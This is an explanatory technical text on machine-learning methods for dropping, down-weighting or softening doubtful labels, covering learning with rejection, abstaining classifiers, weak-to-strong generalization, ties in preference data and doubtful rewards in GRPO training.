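Weighting labels by confidence requires more accurate confidence values than dropping labels does. If the developer weights the 900 routine and hard labels by the stated confidence of Judge C, which is overconfident, those labels are worth 553 clean labels, fewer than the 567 from dropping the hard ones. Dropping only requires confidence values that rank the labels correctly, which Judge C's still do.

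An experiment at OpenAI gives some support to this arithmetic. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the small model was most confident. This helped when only around 60% of the labels were right, and stopped helping once about 70% to 80% were right.

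The formula predicts a similar pattern. If $N$ labels are 60% right on average, using them all at full weight is worth $0.04N$, while using only a fifth of them that are 80% right is worth $0.2 \times 0.36N = 0.072N$. If all $N$ labels are 80% right on average, using them all is worth $0.36N$, while using only a fifth of them is worth $0.2N$ even if that fifth is 100% right.

### When mistakes follow a pattern

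All of this assumes that mistakes are random and cancel out as labels accumulate. Suppose instead that the 70 mistaken verdicts on hard cases all concern proofs that leave out the same special case, and that the supervisor always passes such proofs. The supervisor is still right on 65% of hard cases but wrong on every proof of this type, so no correct verdicts offset the mistakes. Giving each verdict a weight of 0.3 makes the model learn more slowly that such proofs are acceptable, but it still learns it, and more labels would reinforce the error.

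If the developer drops the labels on hard proofs, the model has to judge those proofs from what it learned elsewhere. This helps if the model is right more often than the supervisor. When the supervisor's mistakes are random, a label that is 65% likely to be correct is still weak evidence for the right answer and worth keeping at low weight. The case for dropping labels is much stronger when the mistakes follow a pattern, because some of the labels are then strong evidence for the wrong answer.

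*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a formal version of this point. In its model, training a strong learner on a biased supervisor's labels gives an inconsistent estimate, one that does not approach the truth as the data grow.

Burns and colleagues compared errors a student can reproduce with random errors on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of each question. In one version, the supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. In the other, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the first supervisor's. The student barely improved on the first supervisor but did much better than the second.

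They then made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to each prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" On the original tasks, the student closed about 20% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with true labels. With the opinion in the prompt, it closed 0.2%.

Students learn to copy their supervisor's mistakes as training goes on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have closed 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but a developer needs true labels to find that point.

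Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They warn that this may not last, because future models may be very good at imitating the people who supervise them.

A developer rarely knows how much of a supervisor's error is random. One test is to have a better supervisor check some of the doubtful labels and see whether the mistakes share a feature that the model could detect.

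### Learning what to reject

A fixed threshold on confidence is only one way to choose what to skip. The learner can also discover the doubtful regions for itself. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), train two functions together: a predictor $h$, whose sign gives the answer, and a rejector $r$, which rejects a case when $r(x) \le 0$. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is

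$$L(h, r, x, y) = \mathbf{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\;\mathbf{1}[r(x) \le 0],$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An accepted case costs 1 if the answer is wrong, and a rejected case costs $c$ whatever its label. The definition allows the cost to vary from case to case, as training calls for, although most of their analysis keeps it constant.

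If $h$ and $r$ could be any functions, the best pair would follow Chow's rule. Real learners choose from a limited family, and a threshold on the predictor's own confidence can reject the wrong cases. Cortes and colleagues give an example with cases along a line. The best predictor predicts "plus" to the right of a point $\theta$ and "minus" to the left, and its confidence grows with distance from $\theta$. But the labels at the far left are too mixed to be worth predicting. A confidence threshold rejects cases around $\theta$ and keeps the far left, where the predictor is most confident, whereas a separate rejector can reject only the far left.

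The loss jumps between fixed values, so its gradient gives a training program nothing to follow. They replace it with a smoother upper bound:

$$L_{\text{MH}} = \max\left\{\,1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\left(1 - \tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\right),\;\; 0\,\right\}$$

When the rejector firmly rejects a case, $r(x)$ is strongly negative and the second term is the largest. That term doesn't contain $h$, so the case's label no longer affects the predictor. Hendrickx and colleagues note in their survey that a predictor trained this way can avoid fitting outliers. If the developer instead trains the predictor first and adds a threshold afterwards, the predictor has already learned from every label.

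Cortes and colleagues compared their method with a confidence-based method on seven small datasets. With $c = 0.25$, their method had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a dataset for recognizing skin in images, their method rejected 5% of cases and misclassified 3.0% of the rest, compared with 13.5% for the confidence-based method when it was adjusted to reject the same share.

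But on a dataset about liver disorders, their method rejected 98% of cases. Its loss was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 it would have had if it rejected everything. A learner with a fixed penalty per rejection may learn almost nothing, and a developer who sees a low loss will not notice this without also checking coverage.

Later work extends the approach from two possible answers to many. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) analyses training the predictor and rejector together, as well as a two-stage version in which the predictor is fixed before the rejector is trained. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers the same two settings. The two-stage version suits a finished model that needs a way to abstain, but it can't protect the predictor from bad labels because the predictor has already been trained.

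### The deep abstaining classifier

The image classifier in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* builds rejection into the network itself. For a task with $k$ classes, the network has one more output, "abstain". Write $q$ for the probability it gives to abstaining and $p_j$ for the probability it gives to the labelled class. The loss is

$$L = (1-q)\left(-\log\frac{p_j}{1-q}\right) + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

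The first term is the ordinary loss on the real classes, scaled down as $q$ rises. The second is a penalty for abstaining, and $\alpha$ sets its size. With a very large $\alpha$ the network never abstains, and with $\alpha$ near zero it can abstain on everything at no cost. In between, training raises $q$ on an example whenever

$$\alpha < (1-q)\left(-\log\frac{p_j}{1-q}\right).$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1. If the labelled class has a tenth of the remaining probability, the right-hand side is 2.07 and the network moves towards abstaining. If it has nine tenths, the right-hand side is 0.09 and the network moves away from abstaining. The loss never pushes down the labelled class's score, so the network can keep learning from an example while abstaining on it, and may later stop abstaining.

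The paper argues that if $\alpha$ is fixed, the network will, with enough training, abstain either on everything or on nothing. Its training procedure therefore starts with 20 passes through the data without abstention, then sets $\alpha$ low, so that the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and raises it gradually. Even so, long training at a low learning rate eventually leads the network to memorize the random labels and stop abstaining. The developer has to stop training before that happens, and the paper uses a validation set with clean labels to decide when.

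The first experiments concern structured noise, where bad labels coincide with something visible in the image. The experimenters smudged 10% of the 5,000 training photographs and gave those images random labels. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from over 82% with clean data to under 75%. The abstaining network learned to abstain on almost exactly the smudged images. When it was shown one of them without the smudge, it stopped abstaining and named the object correctly. A new network trained without the images the abstaining network had skipped was clearly more accurate than the ordinary one.

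In another experiment, they blurred 20% of the images and randomized the labels of those images. The abstaining network was right on about 79% of the images it didn't reject. An ordinary network was right on 63% of all images, but that includes the blurred ones, where it had to guess and got only about 10% right. On the sharp images alone, its accuracy works out at about 76%, so the improvement there was about 3 percentage points.

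The third experiment is closest to the problem of hard cases. Every monkey in the training set received a random label. The network learned to recognize monkeys and abstained on about 80% of those in the test set. An ordinary network trained on the same labels often gave monkeys a wrong class with at least 90% confidence, so a threshold on its confidence would have missed many of those mistakes. Although the abstaining network had correctly identified the unreliable labels, the experimenters did not remove the rejected images and retrain this time, because monkeys had no other labels and doing so would have eliminated the class.

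With unstructured noise, the wrong labels fall on random images, so no visible feature marks the mislabeled ones. The paper therefore uses the abstaining network as a filter. It trains the network, removes the examples whose labels differ from the network's predictions when abstaining is not allowed, and trains a new network on the rest. The table gives test accuracy for one network design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The fourth column gives the accuracy with an ideal filter that removes exactly the examples with corrupted labels.

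| Dataset and share of labels corrupted | All labels | After filtering | Ideal filter | Share removed | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 24% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 75% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 18% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 29.5% | 32.2% | 58.5% | 87% | 33% |

Filtering helps in every row, but it helps less where the task is hard and the labels are poor. In the last row, the filter kept 13% of the data, and a third of those labels were wrong. The correctly labeled images it kept made up less than 9% of the original data, down from about 20% before filtering, so it discarded more than half of the good labels along with most of the bad ones.

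The two uses of the network also select images differently. In the monkey experiment, the network abstains based on the picture, so skipping the rejected images would be selection on the question. The filter for random noise removes an image because of its label, which is selection on the label. Such a filter can fail to distinguish a correct label on an unusual picture from a wrong one.

### Choosing between the student and the supervisor

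A language model in training may know more than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues made use of this by training the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on the student's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this closed nearly 80% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what the student achieves when trained on correct labels, on a typical language task. Training on the supervisor's labels alone closed about 25%. But the method gives the labels and the predictions the same relative weight on every question, whether or not the student knows the answer.

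Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, decide for each question whether to skip the supervisor's label. They train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For training examples, they have the student answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with an answer key, and mark each question by whether the student got it right. On new questions, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on a weighted average of the supervisor's label (0.9) and the average label of similar questions (0.1).

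The experiments tested the method on three sets of questions, converted into judgements of whether a proposed answer is right. The student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

| Test set | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, selective training | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
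| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The largest gain was 5.4 points, on SciQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, and the others were about half that size. On the same task, a student trained with the loss function from Burns and colleagues reached 82.2%, so choosing labels question by question added about one point. On BoolQ with GPT-2, that loss function left the student at 62.2%, below its supervisor, while selective training still helped.

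Estimating P(IK) requires a related dataset with known answers, and some of the method's benefit may come from training on that extra data. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, Lang and colleagues also trained the student to predict P(IK) on ARC without using the estimate to choose labels. On SciQ, this training alone raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.0%, most of the way to the full method's 90.6%. On CosmosQA, it reached 82.3%, compared with 83.9% for the full method, so choosing labels clearly mattered there.

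The estimate also has to work when moved from the dataset with answers to the one without. After training on ARC, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training on GSM8K itself raised this to 0.69, but a developer who had those answers would have little need for the supervisor.

P(IK) also measures the student's knowledge, so the method ignores the supervisor's uncertainty when choosing a label. If neither the student nor the supervisor knows the answer, the student still trains on the supervisor's label, even if that label is little better than chance. If the student is confident in a wrong answer, it trains on that answer even when the supervisor's label is correct. The student trains on a label in both cases, so the method never skips a question.

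*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) estimates which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. The supervisor is a small language model. After it answers a question, a small extra network uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. The developer trains this network on a dataset with known answers, then uses it to rank the supervisor's labels on other data and drops the less trustworthy ones. For general-knowledge questions, the network's predictions had an AUROC of 0.92 on datasets it was not trained on. They were less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

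On five sets of general-knowledge questions, a 13-billion-parameter student trained on randomly chosen labels averaged 74.7%. Choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence raised this only to 75.1%, but choosing them by predicted correctness raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% the student reached with true labels. On chess puzzles, the same student reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with true labels.

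Every method in the comparisons used the same number of labels. The results therefore show that the extra network picks better labels than the alternatives, but not whether training on a small trusted set works better than training on the whole pool. Developers face that second question when deciding whether to drop any labels.

To set a threshold, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small checked sample from the new data. If $\hat r$ is the share of wrong labels among the $n$ checked ones above a threshold, then the true share is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

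$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The chosen threshold is the lowest one at which $U$ stays within the target. With 1,000 checked labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of $U$ is 3.9 percentage points, so a 10% target allows at most 6.1% of the checked labels to be wrong. With 200 checked labels, it allows at most 1.3%. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens it. In the demonstration, a target of 10% wrong labels meant keeping only 16.1% of the pool.

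In the chess experiments, the filter also selected puzzles with lower difficulty ratings, on average, than the pool as a whole. A control experiment tested whether this explained the gains by training students on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the filter's 25.4%. For one with 14 billion, it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, while the filter reached 44.1%. The larger student gained from more accurate labels, and the shift towards easy puzzles gave it no advantage.

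## Dropping or down-weighting close preference comparisons

When a rater can barely choose between two answers, their choice is weak evidence about which one is better. Their difficulty in choosing may still be good evidence that the two are about equally good, in which case a reward model should give them similar scores. A developer who drops the comparison loses both kinds of evidence. But a rater may also hesitate because the answers are hard to judge. One answer may then be much better than the other, and if so, recording a tie would teach the model something false.

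### Ties, forced choices and discarded pairs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues kept these two cases apart. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. A verdict of "equally good" entered training as half a vote for each clip. A comparison that the rater could not make "is not included in the database", so only an inability to judge led to skipping. With $\mu$ as the first clip's share of the vote, the loss for one comparison is

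$$L = -\mu \log P(1 \succ 2) - (1-\mu) \log P(2 \succ 1).$$

They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the choice, which limits the effect of mistakes on easy pairs. If the reward model scores the better option 3 points higher, a mistaken answer produces a gradient of about 0.44 on the score difference, compared with 0.95 without this assumption. One mistake then offsets about ten correct answers rather than twenty.

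Developers of language models have since tended to discard close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples. For DPO training, Meta's Llama 3 team used only pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly better. Qwen2's developers avoided close pairs by having a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers.

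NVIDIA went further and removed the option to declare a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, unless neither was valid. The aim was to stop raters from avoiding a choice. This extracted some information from apparent ties, since raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

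The team removed the close calls at a later stage. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar verdicts on a scale from −3 to 3 and rounded the result. They removed the 10% of tasks on which those three verdicts were more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. If two raters slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other, the average was a third of a point, which rounded to zero, so the pair was removed despite its two-to-one majority. Agreement among raters, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over the whole process. But removing disagreement automatically raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right.

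Ties make up a substantial share of human judgements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The median rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Leaving ties out makes one side's lead look larger. Suppose 40 people prefer answer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 67% of the votes and a reward model would learn a score gap of 0.69. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41.

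It can also be clear which of two responses is better even when they are close in quality. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a set of comparisons between AI agents' attempts at the same task. Three AI judges scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a second review, but kept pairs whose median scores differed by only one point because those pairs are the best test of an evaluator.

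### One comparison under four losses

Suppose a rater marks answer A as slightly better than answer B, and other raters agree with such marks 60% of the time. The reward model already puts A ahead by $d = 1$, which amounts to a 73% chance that A is preferred. The developer can discard the comparison, keep it as a tie, soften the label to 60%, or scale the loss by the stated strength. All four are versions of one loss:

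$$L = -w\,\big[\,t \log \sigma(d) + (1-t) \log \sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the target probability that A is preferred and $w$ is the weight of the comparison. The force on the gap is $w\,(t - \sigma(d))$. A positive value widens A's lead and a negative one narrows it. For scaling, the table counts "slightly better" as a third of "much better". The first row shows the ordinary loss as a baseline.

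| Treatment | $t$ | $w$ | Force at a gap of 0 | Force at a gap of 1 | Gap where the force is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.27 | none |
| Discard | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| Keep as a tie | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Soften the label | 0.6 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Scale by strength | 1 | 1/3 | +0.17 | +0.09 | none |

The tie and the softened label both pull A's score back towards B's, because the reward model's probability that A is better is already higher than the rater's. Scaling the loss only slows the growth of the gap between the two scores. The same losses work in DPO, with $d$ as the difference between the two answers' values of $s(y)$.

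At a gap of zero, softening a label to 60% has the same effect as applying the confidence weight $2c-1$, which is 0.2 here, because both give a force of 0.10. Their effects diverge as the gap grows, and the difference matters when many raters judge similar pairs. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A. Training on ordinary labels produces a gap of 0.41, which correctly predicts 60%, and reducing every label's weight equally doesn't change this. If the developer softens every label to 60%, the average target becomes $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ and the gap shrinks to 0.08. The 40 dissenting votes already account for the doubt, so softening counts it twice. Softening is therefore better suited to a label that summarizes several votes than to each separate vote.

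Label smoothing, an older technique, softens every label by the same amount, whether or not the rater hesitated. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that DPO's constant $\beta$ also treats all preferences as equally decisive, and it lets $\beta$ vary instead.

### Using the strength that raters state

Another way to use stated strength is to require a bigger lead for stronger preferences. The margin loss is $-\log \sigma(d - m)$, where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". In the example, it widens A's lead with a force of 0.50, nearly twice that of the ordinary loss, so it gives strong preferences more weight without reducing the weight of weak ones.

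Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, the resulting models scored 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7, respectively. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. NVIDIA kept the scaled loss as its default for the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

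Scaling has an advantage of about one point. The experiment shows that a slight but agreed preference should count for less than a strong one, but not whether the discarded 22% would have helped or harmed, because the team removed the near-zero comparisons before training with any of the losses.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are also a convention. "Much better" may not mean three times as much as "slightly better", and two raters may use the words differently. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equal spacing by default. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the scale by collecting judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. It requires only that the stronger preference have a margin at least as large as the weaker one's.

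### What happens when ties stay in

Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO can use ties. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The Chinese–English task had about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, 15% of the data.

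Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so each tied pair entered training as if one answer had clearly won. Leaving out the ties gave the best results on all three tasks, including a smaller French–English one.

They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one that has a third outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model, which dates from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive:

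$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

A tie has the probability that remains after a win and a loss. With $\alpha = \log 3$, the paper's value, two answers with equal scores tie half the time. At a score gap of 3, the better answer wins 87% of the time, ties 11% and loses 2%. Training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together. With this loss, adding tied pairs no longer lowered performance. The models reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO trained without ties, while staying closer to the reference model.

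In the same experiment, the model trained only on clear pairs was nearly certain about many new pairs that were practically equal, sometimes in favour of one answer and sometimes of the other. Its score gap on new tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. For the model trained on ties as well, with the Rao-Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. When Chen and colleagues used the scores to sort new pairs into wins and ties, the model trained without ties recognized 33% of the ties and the Rao-Kupper model 72%. The Rao-Kupper model was somewhat worse at recognizing clear pairs (75% against 87%).

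False certainty about ties may do little harm in a language model that only has to write good translations. It matters more in a reward model, because reinforcement learning uses the differences between its scores as a training signal. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models often give the two items in a tied pair quite different scores. It uses a loss that includes ties as a possible outcome to bring those differences close to zero.

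Including ties does not always make a difference. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle environments, using comparisons from an oracle that knew the true outcome. Some comparisons were exact ties. Dropping the ties led to similar errors as training on them with a target of 0.5, and neither method was consistently better across three environments. One explanation for such results is that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026).

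The model therefore learns most from ties on which it has a strong preference that it shouldn't have. *Selective Tie Learning* creates such ties by taking a preferred answer and changing only features that should not affect its quality. If length is such a feature, a tie between a short answer and a padded version of it counters a bias towards length. No confidence threshold would catch this bias when raters and judges share it.

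These ties came from a metric for the translation pairs, a trained model for the summaries, and exact calculation for the puzzle outcomes, rather than from a rater's hesitation. The results support keeping a comparison as a tie when the answers are known to be close, but they don't support recording a tie whenever a rater is unsure.

### Labels that reward models dispute

Many datasets record which answer the rater chose but not how strong the preference was. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated that strength afterwards in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons, using a different data order for each model. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about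 a quarter of the comparisons, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on those labels.

As a check on the measure, GPT-4 judged the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of the pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. In one pair near zero, a user had asked for help with a running routine, and the two replies were almost interchangeable because both asked what the user had in mind.

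Next they trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data separately.

| Share of the data, weakest first | Result of training on that share alone |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | About as good as guessing |
| 40–100% | Clearly better than guessing |

The two weak groups should be treated differently. When the team reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, training on them improved the reward model, so discarding them would have lost useful information. Comparisons near zero made little difference to accuracy either way. Softening their labels had almost no effect, and adding a margin helped slightly. Training reward models with margins and with reversed or softened labels for the disputed pairs also made later reinforcement learning more stable. The resulting language models improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests.

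The spread across the ensemble's ten models was largest for pairs at the two extremes of the average gap and smallest for those in the middle. Dropping the pairs with the largest spread would therefore have removed many of the clearest preferences and kept the near-ties.

A label that conflicts with the others may still be right. If most raters favour long answers, reversing a careful rater's vote for a short, correct one would strengthen that bias. GPT-4's agreement is reassuring only to the extent that GPT-4 doesn't share the bias. The study also has no record of how sure the raters were, so it can't show how well the same comparisons could have been identified from the raters' own doubt.

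### Comparisons that are hard for the learner

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, filter comparisons by how hard they are for the model being trained. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data in half at random, trains a model on each half with DPO, and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this three times and averages the losses for each comparison, all of which come from models that never trained on it. It then keeps the comparisons with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easy to hard.

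They kept the easier half of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of answer comparisons. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| All, with suspected errors reversed | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| All, with every label softened to 60% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
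| Easier half only | 28.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO also beat every alternative training method tested on this measure, the best of which reached 23.7% and 22.2%. It tends to produce longer answers, which can impress judges, but most of the gain remained when the score controlled for length. Excluding hard comparisons mattered more than ordering the rest, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

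Gao and colleagues argue that most hard comparisons are too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons in a smaller dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached them. On UltraFeedback, reversing the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model produced only the marginal gains shown in the table.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If half of the hardest comparisons had wrong labels, reversing every label would still leave half wrong, so the first test rules out only that nearly all were wrong. They also ran it on a dataset known for its clean labels. They note that UltraFeedback contains mislabelled examples and that its hard comparisons did more harm. The second test could correct only the errors that the separate reward model recognized. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did get better results by reversing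 labels, but they reversed only the fifth that conflicted with the predictions of ten models, in a dataset where crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers had agreed on just 63% of comparisons.

The best evidence that difficulty depends on the learner comes from models of different sizes. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the comparisons, while one with 14 billion performed best with the easiest 81%. Mislabelling alone would not explain this difference, because a label's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on which model later trains on it. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own ranking of the data than with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking.

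Selective DPO is therefore evidence for skipping comparisons that a model can't yet learn from, but it doesn't test a threshold on the supervisor's confidence. A rater may be sure of a comparison that a small model can't learn. The model may also easily learn a comparison the rater is unsure of, because the rater's mistakes follow a simple pattern. A developer who skips comparisons based on the learner's loss should at least rank them again when moving to a larger model, or that model will miss comparisons it could have used.

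Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, keep all the comparisons and change what the model learns from each. After an initial period of ordinary DPO, the method compares the learner's current score gap $m$ for a pair with the gaps on other recent pairs. A gap well above average suggests a correct label, one well below average suggests a reversed label, and one near the average suggests a tie. The three possibilities have weights $q$ that sum to 1:

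$$L = -q_{\text{correct}} \log \sigma(m) - q_{\text{reversed}} \log \sigma(-m) + q_{\text{tie}} \log\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

The last term pulls the gap towards zero. When no possibility stands out, the method stays close to ordinary DPO, so it trains on an unclear case's original label at full strength instead of skipping the case.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's answers beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Its advantage over filtering was less consistent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a 7-billion-parameter model, the method won 56.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25% on a second benchmark, while ROPO, which filters out suspect labels, won 56.5% and 55%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than ordinary DPO on two of seven benchmarks.

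Because the method relies on the learner's own judgments, it can reverse a correct label, and its "tie" category includes both pairs of equally good answers and pairs the learner can't yet tell apart. Cho and colleagues did check for self-confirmation and found that the sorting remained stable.

### What softened labels change

The effect of softening labels may not show up in a reward model's accuracy. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 comparisons, using five versions of the reward-model loss. With each version, they compared ordinary labels with three kinds of softened labels. The first kind gave each pair its own target, and the second gave all pairs from the same source their average target. The third shuffled the individual targets among pairs from the same source, so the amount of softening no longer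 matched the pair.

Every softened model's accuracy was within one percentage point of that with ordinary labels. The score gaps differed much more. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the average gap was 90% of its original size with individual targets, 83% with average targets and 82% with shuffled ones. Individual targets preserved the largest gaps under all five losses.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the scores changed when they edited an answer's length, sentiment or agreement with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, shuffled targets reduced this sensitivity the most and individual targets the least. Softening can therefore make a reward model less responsive to superficial changes even when it is applied to the wrong pairs. Under another loss, individual targets reduced the sensitivity more than average targets did, so a developer can't assume a softening scheme will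 work the same way with a different loss.

The targets in this study all lay between 0.905 and 0.995. Even the softest implies a score gap of about 2.25, far above the 0.41 that suits a comparison with a 60% target. A statistical model computed the targets from features of the answers, without using raters' stated confidence. No language model was trained on the resulting rewards, which Lin and colleagues name as a next step. So far, the case for softening close comparisons instead of dropping them rests on better-behaved score gaps, and there is little evidence that softening improves the language model's answers.

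## What to do with a doubtful reward in reinforcement learning

A doubtful preference comparison affects only its own term in the loss. But GRPO measures each answer's reward against the group's mean, so any value the developer substitutes for a doubtful reward also changes what the model learns from verdicts that are not in doubt.

### One group of four answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. An AI judge gives the first two a 100% chance of being right, the third 0%, and the fourth 60%. The trainer calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

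| Treatment of the fourth answer | Its reward | Each right answer | Wrong answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as right | 1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Mask it | – | +0.33 | −0.67 | no update |
| Score it zero | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Use the probability | 0.6 | +0.35 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| Use a pessimistic reward | 0.3 | +0.425 | −0.575 | −0.275 |
| Drop the whole prompt | – | no update | no update | no update |

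With masking, the model learns from the differences in reward among the three answers the judge is sure about. The fourth adds nothing to the update directly, though its probability can still change as the others change. The trainer also has to leave the masked answer out of the mean reward. If it is counted as a zero, the other three get advantages of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, the same as if the judge had failed the fourth answer.

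Giving doubtful answers a reward of zero teaches the model, over many prompts, to avoid whatever makes the judge unsure. Using the probability of 0.6 as the reward barely changes how likely the model is to give the answer, and the pessimistic reward of 0.3 discourages the answer about half as strongly as zero does.

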